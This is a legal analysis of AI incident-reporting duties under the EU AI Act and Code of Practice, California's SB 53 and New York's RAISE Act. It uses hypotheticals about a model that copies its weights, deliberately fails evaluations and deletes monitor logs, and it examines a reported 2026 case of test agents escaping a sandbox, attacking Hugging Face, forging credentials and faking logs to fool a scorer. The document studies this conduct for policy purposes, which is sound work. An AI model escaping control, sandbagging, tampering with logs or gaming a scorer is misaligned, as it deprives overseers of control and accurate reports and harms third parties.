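The five-day deadline applies to a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Such a breach need not cause injury or property damage. But the Act's definition in Article 3(49), which prevails over the Code's, does not mention cybersecurity.

Suppose Heron copies its own weights to a rented server outside the company during a capability evaluation, and engineers notice and delete the copy an hour later. In California, this is not reportable under the category for weights, because nobody died or was injured. Under the Code, the answer depends on whether a breach counts as a serious incident in itself or only sets the deadline for reporting an incident that already meets the AI Act's definition.

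There is a good case that a breach counts as a serious incident in itself. Measure 9.3 lists it with deaths and infrastructure failures among the results that start a reporting period. The drafters would have had little reason to mention self-exfiltration if they wanted reports only of harmful cases, since a model that copies its weights is unlikely to have killed anyone within five days. Under another recital, signatories should interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. AI Frontiers' commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also counts "major cybersecurity breaches" among serious incidents.

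If a breach counts in itself, the Code's definitions make the category broad. Exfiltration is defined as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model or an unauthorised actor, so Heron might only have to access the file, not move it. Under the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is the minimum that a term covers, so self-exfiltration and cyberattacks would always be serious breaches, and a signatory could not avoid reporting one by calling it minor.

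The argument that the words about breaches only set a deadline rests on the glossary's rule that the Act's definition prevails. The drafters wrote that rule for this kind of conflict. As CSET notes, the safety chapter mainly addresses the four duties in Article 55(1), and the reporting duty there is limited to serious incidents. On this view, the words about breaches would still shorten some deadlines. If Heron attacked a factory's network and wrecked its machinery, the developer would have to report within five days instead of the 15 allowed for other property damage.

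On the law alone, the deadline view seems stronger, and it is clearly right for a company that has not signed the Code and so is bound only by the Act. A signatory that did not report a harmless breach would take a greater risk, because the Commission's enforcement for signatories focuses on the Code, and a reader of Measure 9.3 would naturally conclude that a breach must be reported within five days. Reporting also carries fairly little legal risk, since the Code recognises that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

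The disagreement can affect when a report is due as well as whether one is due. Suppose engineers learn on March 1 that Heron broke into a hospital's network during a test, and on March 8 the hospital tells them that a patient died because of it. If the breach counts in itself, the first report was due by March 6, before the developer knew about the death. Otherwise, the developer probably had nothing to report until March 8, when the five days start.

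Many breaches will also meet the Act's definition because of the harm they cause. If Heron copies patients' files from the hospital, the incident may involve an infringement of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. The definition refers to infringing obligations, and Heron has no legal obligations, so the provider would have to ask whether it or the hospital failed to meet one. It is at least arguable that one of them did if the provider's model took medical records that the provider had no right to process.

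### Deception and loss of control as risks to assess

The Code deals with deception at length in its rules on risk assessment, but not in its rules on incidents. Its glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. The definition expressly includes behaviour that pursues a goal involving evading oversight, such as underperforming when a model detects that it is being evaluated.

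This definition is broader than SB 53's deception clause in some ways. The false belief can be anyone's, so a model that regularly misleads pharmacists about whether it has checked a dose is deceptive even if it is honest with its developer. The definition also does not mention intent. If Heron always overstates how many tests its code has passed because of a quirk in its training, it systematically produces false beliefs, though a single miscount would not be systematic.

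A model that recognises a test and deliberately fails 30 of 50 hacking tasks fits the definition almost exactly. Under SB 53, its developer would have to ask whether the engineers had designed the test to elicit this behaviour. Under the Code, the result is not a serious incident whether or not they had, but a signatory must address it as part of assessing the model.

The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to deceive, to evade human oversight and to recognise when it is being evaluated, as well as a tendency to use deception harmfully. Signatories must use testing methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, since a low score may otherwise mean little. They then estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm could be, allow a safety margin for tests that may have missed something, and decide whether the risk is acceptable.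 If it is not, they must add safeguards and reassess the risk before they continue developing, releasing or using the model.

Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals among the possible causes.

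The word "reliably" suggests that a model doesn't have to escape everyone's control permanently. If Heron ignores one stop command in 50, its developer can usually shut it down but cannot rely on doing so. The developer would have to consider this when assessing the risk, but an ignored command would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the harmful results in Article 3(49).

A developer that finds deception in a test may therefore have to change its plans for the model even if it does not have to file an incident report. In this respect the Code may affect a company's conduct more than SB 53 does, since a report to California would not by itself require the developer to fix anything. Without an incident report, the AI Office can still learn about the deception from the Model Report, which signatories submit before release.

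Deception in a test can also become part of a serious incident later. Suppose Heron's deliberate failures convince its developer that it is bad at hacking, and the developer releases it with light safeguards. Six months later, a customer uses it to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The Act covers indirect causes. The developer's report must describe the chain of events and any safeguards the model got around. If the developer knows by then that Heron failed the test deliberately, the report should include that.

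### Near misses

The glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but "ultimately did not". Heron's 20-minute escape into another company's server would probably qualify if the server controlled anything important. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own.

Near misses enter an incident report only as supporting information. Under Measure 9.2, the report should include patterns, such as data on near misses, that the signatory detected while monitoring the model after release and can reasonably assume are connected to the incident. If Heron injures a patient in June after three similar close calls in customers' hospitals, the close calls belong in the report. If nobody is injured, the developer never has to report them as incidents. A model's escape from a pre-release test would not fall under this item, because the Code defines monitoring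 after release as starting when the model goes on the market.

Signatories must still take near misses into account when identifying a model's risks. They must also reassess their safety framework, the document describing how they manage those risks, if a near miss suggests that one of their models poses an unacceptable risk. A near miss involving a competitor's model also counts if that model is similar to one of theirs.

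This gives the AI Office an indirect way to learn about a serious near miss. If a signatory changes its framework because of one, it must explain how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company that tightened its sandbox rules after Heron's escape would have to give a reason, but could probably do so in general terms. A company that decided its framework was already adequate would not need to write an entry.

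The drafting history does not show that near misses or test behaviour were ever separately reportable. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final safety chapter. Its introduction says the drafters left out key performance indicators and instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". That phrase is too general to show whether the treatment of incidents changed, and it could equally refer to reports on a model's risks.

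The chairs who led the drafting acknowledged that the chapter involved difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They did not give near misses as an example, but the Act's definition of a serious incident was an obvious constraint, because Article 55(1)(c) requires reports of serious incidents and a near miss is by definition not one.

### Testing before release

Commitment 9 covers development and does not exclude evaluations, so a signatory whose unreleased model causes a death during a test has committed to reporting it. Whether the EU AI Act requires that report is less certain.

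Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, even free of charge.

Several other provisions support reading this as a complete exemption for unreleased models. The Act defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, so a developer is arguably not yet the provider of a model it is still testing. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 25, in the text from the Future of Life Institute, applies the exemption to "product-oriented" testing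 as well as pure science, so a company preparing Heron for sale could rely on it.

The opposing argument is that the duties in Article 55 would make little sense if they began only at release. The article requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. Recital 115, also reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies the reporting duty when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". At least one duty in the Act plainly applies to unreleased models, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training has finished.

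The European Commission leans towards the broader view. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main training that gives the model its general abilities. The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk throughout that lifecycle. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, likewise concludes that obligations covering the whole lifecycle apply from the start of pre-training.

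The passage on the lifecycle requires "governance mitigations" throughout but does not mention incident reporting by name. The Code, published eight days before the guidelines, uses the same term for a group of commitments that includes Commitment 9. If the Commission meant the term in the same sense, it expects providers to have incident reporting in place before release. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

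For an entirely new model, the wording of the Act favours the exemption. Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing, while Article 55(1)(c) does not mention incidents before release. The recital about development cannot settle the matter. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out, about another recital, that a recital cannot override the Act's provisions. The word "development" in Article 55 would still have a purpose under this reading, since companies keep developing models after release.

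Suppose Heron causes a death in a test in March and goes on sale in the EU in June. If the exemption meant the Act did not apply in March, it is unclear whether the developer ever has to report the death, because Article 55(1)(c) does not require a company to report past incidents when it releases a model. Under the Code, the report was due in March. A signatory that did not send it would have broken its commitment, but the Commission could fine it for failing to report only if the Act also required the report.

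The Commission's reporting template, published on November 4, 2025, does not resolve whether providers must report incidents that happen during testing. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the template is meant to help providers show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), and that its fields follow the information required by Commitment 9. That information does not include whether the incident happened in a test. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would promote consistent reporting, but a consistent format does not establish which incidents the Act covers.

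### When a model no longer counts as unreleased

The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the model goes on the market or into service. Engineers keep testing models after release, and the exemption does not cover those tests.

The Commission's broad interpretation of "model" narrows the exemption further. Under its guidelines, everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run counts as the same model. Suppose a developer releases Heron in January, gives it several months of further training in hacking, and tests the improved version in May. Even if the developer plans to sell that version under a new name, the Commission would treat it as a model that has been on the market since January. The exemption would apply only to a successor with its own pre-training run.

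Internal use may also end the exemption for testing. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model used only by its developer's staff. An AI system goes into service when its developer supplies it "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into such a system. So if the developer's engineers in Dublin start using Heron on Monday to maintain the company's code, a test on Tuesday may no longer be exempt.

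There are two main objections to this. The first is that Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Maintaining the software behind a public chatbot is probably essential to a service, but sorting the company's own invoices is not. The second is that staff who use Heron only in San Francisco are not using it in the EU. Pistillo suggests the Act may still apply if the system's output is used in the EU, for example by European colleagues.

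Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, borrowing EU chemicals law's distinction between small, controlled experiments and research aimed at a product. On this reading, model organisms, which are deliberately flawed research models, would count as scientific research, but Heron would not because its developer built it to sell. Pistillo doubts how far the comparison holds, since some purely scientific projects are enormous.

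The table applies these rules to a test in which Heron causes a patient's death. A signatory's commitment under the Code covers all five tests, so the last column concerns only the Act.

| What the developer is testing | Does the Act require a report? |
|---|---|
| A new model that nobody has released or used | Probably not, because of Article 2(8), though the Commission's guidelines point the other way |
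| An unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a released model | Yes, on the Commission's view of what a model is |
| A model already on the EU market | Yes |
| An unreleased model that staff in the EU already use in their work | Arguably, if the work is essential to a product or affects people's rights |
| An unreleased model in a planned real-world trial | Arguably, because Article 2(8) does not exempt such trials |

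A test is harder to classify when the system escapes its sandbox and reaches real computers. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Engineers who meant to keep Heron in a sandbox were not running such a trial.

A better argument is that Article 2(8) exempts an "activity", and that breaking into a hospital is not part of testing a model in a sandbox. According to Recital 25, the exemption exists to leave research and development undisturbed, and reporting a stranger's death to the AI Office would do little to disturb it. The developer could reply that the break-in began with the test and would not have happened without it. But that reasoning would extend the exemption to any harm an unreleased model did after escaping, no matter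 where or when.

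## Where evaluation findings are disclosed when they are not incidents

A test result that is not an incident can still reach officials or the public by other routes. In the EU, a signatory of the Code of Practice must describe a serious finding of deception to the AI Office around the time it releases the model. California and New York ask for less detail and make it easier to leave the finding out. If the developer never releases the model, officials may not hear of the finding in any of the three places.

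Suppose that on March 1, 2027, engineers at a large frontier developer run a test designed to elicit deception from a model called Heron. They tell Heron that a monitor will block its work and give it a mock log that it can edit. Heron deletes incriminating lines in 40 of 100 runs. The evaluation exclusion applies in both California and New York, and nobody is harmed, so no one has to file an incident report. Further training cuts the rate to 3 in 100, and the developer releases Heron on June 1.

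### California's transparency report

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. In the text AGORA reproduces, the basic report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to include test results, so a developer with revenue of $500 million or less could lawfully leave out Heron's deletions.

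A large developer must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The evaluation exclusion doesn't affect this duty, because it limits only the definition of an incident. The summaries must therefore cover the deception test if it was part of such an assessment. There is a good argument that it was, since catastrophic risk includes mass harm from a model evading its developer's control. But the developer writes the framework, and if the framework lists only tests of hacking skill and weapons knowledge, the developer can call the deception test research and omit it.

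The developer could also argue that it need not report results from before the extra training. The report has to cover risks from the model being released, and that version deletes lines in only 3 of 100 runs. SB 53 does not expressly require results for earlier versions.

A developer that includes the finding can be brief, because the law requires only summaries. It might be enough to write that Heron "sometimes tried to avoid monitoring in adversarial tests", without giving the rate or describing the scenario.

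The main limit on what the developer can omit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The developer could not claim that Heron had never tried to avoid monitoring. If it wrote only that it had tested Heron for deception and found a low risk, omitting the 40% figure might make that statement misleading, although the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Because the ban applies to statements, saying nothing about deception may be legally safer than saying a little.

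The developer may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This could justify withholding how Heron edited the log, but probably not the fact that it did. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, but it does not have to explain why it left a finding out of the report.

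The bill's supporters expected more disclosure. In a letter quoted in the Senate's September 2025 floor analysis, Secure AI Project (a sponsor of the bill) and its allies wrote that transparency reports would include the results of pre-release risk assessments, which the working group behind SB 53 had called "early indicators" of a model's effects on society. They also traced one numbered paragraph of the bill to the group's call for clarity about how developers justify their safety decisions. In the enacted law, the paragraph with that number only lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card.

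A system card is a developer's description of a new model and the tests run on it. A full entry for Heron would describe the mock log and the warning, give both rates and explain the training between them. Companies have sometimes published this much without SB 53 requiring it. The 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model's rate of covert actions before and after training, months before the law's duties began. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. SB 53 would let either company publish much less about such tests.

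No agency has the job of comparing transparency reports with developers' test logs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### Internal-use summaries and the published framework

A large developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES accepts these summaries confidentially, as it does incident reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The agency's annual report covers only incidents, so the public may never learn how many summaries it received.

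Cal OES can learn of a finding through this route before the model is released. Suppose the developer plans to let its staff use Heron for coding from April, assesses the risk in late March and sends its summaries at the end of each quarter. Cal OES could learn of the deletions on March 31, two months before the release. If the developer finishes the assessment a week later, Cal OES may not learn of them until June 30, when customers have had Heron for a month.

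SB 53 sets no minimum content for a summary and does not directly require an assessment. But a large developer must have and comply with a framework that covers risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight. An assessment of Heron's internal use that ignored its 40% rate of hiding commands would be hard to defend. The developer could still assess the risk properly and then summarise it for Cal OES as "moderate, and reduced by additional monitoring". The ban on misleading statements would apply, since it also covers statements that are not public, but a vague summary isn't necessarily misleading.

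If staff only test Heron and never use it for work, the developer can argue that there is no internal use to assess. SB 53 does not define internal use, so testing could arguably count. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, which supports the developer's reading.

The framework is public, but it describes procedures rather than findings, so the developer can leave the deletions out of it. However, a promise in the framework to publish the results of deception tests would be binding. If the finding leads to a material change to the framework, such as requiring two independent monitors for Heron, the developer must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. In the justification, the developer could cite "new evidence about monitoring" without naming Heron.

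A framework is more useful when it is precise. In a post on SB 53, Anthropic argues that transparency standards should be "flexible, lightweight requirements" that can adapt as best practices emerge. This makes sense because testing methods change quickly, but a vague promise is hard to break. The Future of Life Institute recommends in its index that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. If Heron's framework set a limit of 10% for hiding actions from a monitor, the March result would clearly exceed it. If the framework only promised to address "significant" deception, it would be debatable whether the result qualified.

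### The same routes in New York

From January 1, 2027, large developers will have the same three duties in New York. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, says that New York's frameworks must be more detailed than California's. Morrison Foerster describes the required frameworks as identical, but the text from the New York State Senate supports the guide. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A developer that has described its tests in detail will find it harder to claim that a deception test was not part of its risk assessment.

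The transparency report has the same contents in both states, so the developer could omit the deletions in New York for the same reasons as in California. The rules on internal-use summaries differ more:

- The New York office must agree to any schedule other than every three months.
- The office may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider passing them to the Attorney General. California's provision on sharing information mentions incident reports and employees' reports, but not summaries.
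- The office's annual report may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could therefore mention a pattern of deception in tests, without naming the companies.

The RAISE Act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts reports on internal use from public records requests if a developer submits them under section 1421, but the duty to submit summaries is in section 1422. Someone who wanted to read the summary about Heron could argue that the exemption does not apply. A court would probably treat the reference to section 1421 as a mistake, since the Act also requires the office to limit access to these reports.

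The office could also use its rulemaking power to require the results of deception tests.

### The EU Model Report

Under Commitment 7 of the Code's safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report on each model it releases. The report must contain all evaluation results "relevant to understanding the systemic risks" of the model. Because the Code treats deception as a source of systemic risk, the report would almost certainly have to include the March result. Besides the 3 in 100 figure, the report must describe the tasks, the scoring and how the signatory elicited the model's behaviour, and compare scores across versions of the model.

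The signatory must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If the signatory picks five of the 100 March runs at random, there is about a 93% chance that at least one shows a deletion. For the released version, with three deletions in 100 runs, the chance is only about 14%. The Code partly fixes this by also requiring any run that "materially" helps to explain a risk, and at least one of the three deletion runs should qualify.

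The signatory must then justify in detail why the risk is acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, which might include a deletion rate above 5%. The signatory must also describe the limits of its safeguards. One limit the Code gives as an example is that training on instances of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify. This is a concern with Heron, because its measured deletion rate may have dropped either because it became more honest or because it got better at hiding deletions.

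The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. In this case the deadline is June 1, three months after the test. The signatory can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim report must include the justification but need not include the full test results, so the AI Office might not see the runs until about three weeks after customers get Heron.

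The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. For example, a test in September might show that Heron now hides its deletions. Near misses involving Heron or a similar model can also be grounds for an update. The signatory must complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office access to it within five business days of final internal approval. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

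Signatories also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release, and the AI Office can request it. They publish a summary of their Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

A company that has not signed the Code does not have to write a Model Report in this form. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidance that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

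### What an employee can disclose

If the developer leaves the deletions out of every document, an engineer who saw them could tell the authorities herself. SB 53's employee protections are in the Labor Code, which has its own definition of a critical safety incident. The codified text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* includes the deception clause and the evaluation exclusion, although *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) lists only the three harm categories in this definition.

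The two definitions do differ in other ways:

| | Definition for developers' reports | Definition in the Labor Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models | Foundation models, with no computing threshold |
| Access to, modification or copying of weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Also if it causes damage to or loss of property |
| Deception clause and evaluation exclusion | Included | Included |

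The Labor Code uses its definition of "critical safety incident" mainly to decide who counts as a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. The exclusion should not affect the engineer's status, because she is assessing that risk when she uses a staged setting to test whether Heron would deceive the developer in real work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the definition of "covered employee" as ambiguous but says it probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety.

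A covered employee can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. She can do this even if there has been no incident or violation of the law, and the evaluation exclusion does not limit what she can disclose. Deletions from a mock log might not be enough on their own to give the engineer reasonable cause. Her case would be stronger if Heron could also carry out major cyberattacks and the developer was about to give it access to real systems.

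Kodama and Chen, and the Institute for Law & AI, point out that California's general whistleblower law also protects all employees, not just covered employees, who report a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading transparency report. But if the developer lawfully left the finding out, there is no violation to report.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. The company must send an employee who uses it monthly updates on its investigation, and must share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but if her identity leaks and the company retaliates, SB 53 protects her only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. The Institute for Law & AI criticises this mismatch and the $10,000 maximum state fine for retaliation.

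It also notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that outside evaluators, like contractors, are unprotected. The lack of protection matters for test findings because companies often hire outsiders to run tests.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but New York's general whistleblower law may be more useful to the engineer than California's. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the New York law protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of dangers to even one person.

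The EU Code of Practice lists non-retaliation as one of several "examples of indicators" of a healthy risk culture. This is weaker than Kodama and Chen's description, which says signatories commit not to retaliate against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. However, since August 2026, workers with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection under the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the AI Office has an online tool for receiving their reports.

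### How far these routes make up for the exclusion

| Route | When it could disclose the March 1 finding | Must it give the rate of 40 in 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (both states) | June 1, to the public | No |
| Internal-use summary (both states) | Often within about three months of an assessment, to the state office | No |
| Published framework (both states) | Only if the finding leads to a material change | No |
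| Model Report (EU) | June 1, or about three weeks later, to the AI Office | Yes, if relevant to systemic risk |
| Disclosure by an employee | At any time | No, it depends on what she chooses to disclose |

All the mandatory routes are slower than an incident report. If the exclusion had not applied and the finding had met the other elements of the deception clause, the developer would have had to report it to New York within days and to California by about mid-March. The transparency report would come 11 weeks after the California deadline. That delay matters more if staff give Heron access to real systems in April than if it stays in a sandbox until June.

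The Model Report would give the AI Office far more information about Heron's behaviour than California's four-item form would give Cal OES, so it more than makes up for the detail lost without an incident report. The American documents do not make up for that loss, because a developer can lawfully reduce the finding to a sentence and in some cases omit it. Officials in Sacramento and Albany may therefore know less about a test in California than officials in Brussels do.

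The largest gap concerns models that never reach the market. Suppose the developer cancels Heron because of the March result. Without a release, nothing triggers a transparency report or a Model Report. If staff never used Heron for their work, there may be no internal-use summary either. The AI Office might know that Heron exists, because companies must notify the Commission of very large models early, and it could ask for the test records. But it would have to know what to ask for, and it is uncertain how far the AI Act applies to an unreleased model. An employee could still come forward, although she would struggle to show that a cancelled model poses a substantial danger. The developer could then train Heron's successor with the same methods without any authority knowing why it had cancelled Heron.

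## How the definitions apply to the 2026 breakouts from test environments

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. A California official told lawmakers that the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That conclusion was reasonable on the facts public at the time, but it became harder to defend in late August, when outside investigators found that agents had tried to tamper with logs.

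### How the models reached Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on a computer independently) started leaving notes for one another during training runs. They left the notes on an internal server meant to supply them with software. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access around the same time.

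On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym used a forged credential to gain administrator rights over the software server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on July 4, and on July 5 responders found signs that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed on July 7 after repairs.

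The next day, agents found another way onto the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems that run its live service. They ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

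Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected too. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. On July 19, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity on its own network. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same and told the public on July 21.

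GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release attacked Hugging Face without being told to. The prototype carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to measure their full ability.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer, the program that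 marks the test, to accept their cheating, partly by trying to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake.

The investigation covered only June 26 to July 13, according to Wijk and colleagues, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the start at July 7. Either way, it left out the warning signs in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

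### The deception clause applied to the attack

None of the published accounts reports a death or injury, so the harm categories in SB 53 do not apply. Hundreds of agents attacked another company for two and a half days, which is a loss of control by any ordinary standard, but California requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or injury. The attack could be reportable only under the deception clause.

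The clause requires "deceptive techniques". When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case in July, public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later findings provide that evidence. An agent that fakes a log so that a scorer will accept its cheating is trying to mislead, which is deception even if the term requires intent. The forged credential in June is another example.

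The deception must also be against the developer. The logs, the scorer and the software server all belonged to OpenAI, so this requirement is met. Any deception of Hugging Face does not count, because it did not develop the models.

It is harder to show that the agents used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Leaving the sandbox defeated a control, but a model can exploit a software flaw without deceiving anyone. Tampering with logs is deceptive, but it seems to have been aimed at the scorer, and scoring a test is arguably not monitoring. Unlike a model that fails hacking tasks on purpose, these agents tried to get credit for tasks they had not solved. A false score would therefore have made them look more dangerous than they were and given OpenAI no reason to relax its precautions.

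OpenAI could therefore argue that the agents cheated on a test without subverting any safety measure. But staff rely on logs and transcripts to find out what a model did, and a fake log or transcript misleads them whatever the model's reason for faking it. The forged credential is a clearer case of subverting a safety measure, because it deceived a system that controlled access. OpenAI reported the flaw behind it to the software's maker on July 6, so its engineers probably understood by then how the agents had got in.

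The evaluation exclusion should not apply, because OpenAI designed the testing to measure "underlying cyber capabilities". Even if ExploitGym had been a deception test, its context would not naturally include another company's servers.

The main obstacle is the risk element, because Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the attack met it. Later findings weaken their case by showing that agents OpenAI had tried to keep apart worked together for days on an attack nobody had requested. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and this was such an attack, though on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned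 Obsolescence, used the same phrase and added that it might be the last such warning.

OpenAI says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the attack as unsafe, and that the prototype was never going to be released. Neither point settles the matter, because catastrophic risk includes risk from developing a model, and the guardrails were off during development. If OpenAI's controls had worked as intended, the agents would have had no way to reach Hugging Face. Compared with that baseline, the incident shows a large increase in the risk of harm to outsiders. It less clearly shows a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, since the agents were looking for test answers and did nothing close to that much harm.

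The deception and the danger also came from different acts. Under the clause, the model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk. OpenAI could argue that faking a log to pass a test demonstrates very little risk, and that the attack on Hugging Face demonstrates more but did not deceive OpenAI. According to noze, however, the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the break-in was a step in deceiving the developer, it is fair to judge the risk from both acts together.

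Given the evidence available since late August, the case for reporting seems slightly stronger than the case against, though a court could easily disagree about the risk. That evidence largely settles whether the agents used deception and helps show whether they subverted monitoring, but it doesn't settle the size of the risk.

### Cal OES's answer and the other readings

Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, said at an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Five days earlier, OpenAI had described the agents' message board at a security conference, but the technical report and the independent investigation did not appear until August 26.

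In the remarks quoted, Snow did not say which element was missing, and neither did a Cal OES spokesperson in a later statement. He most likely meant the amount of harm, because the committees' background paper for the hearing left out the deception clause. If he was relying on that paper, he had not considered the clause. He may instead have considered it and concluded that the risk element was not met, as Arnold and Llerena had suggested. Under the first explanation, Cal OES would never expect a report of harmless deception in future, but under the second it would expect one if the evidence of risk were stronger.

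At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reports.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same result for a different reason, saying that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. On this any-test reading, no evidence about faked logs could make the incident reportable. KQED also says the reporting duty covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception clause. But the exclusion is part of that clause and limits nothing else. If the law covered only harmful incidents, it would not contain the exclusion, and a test that killed someone would be reportable.

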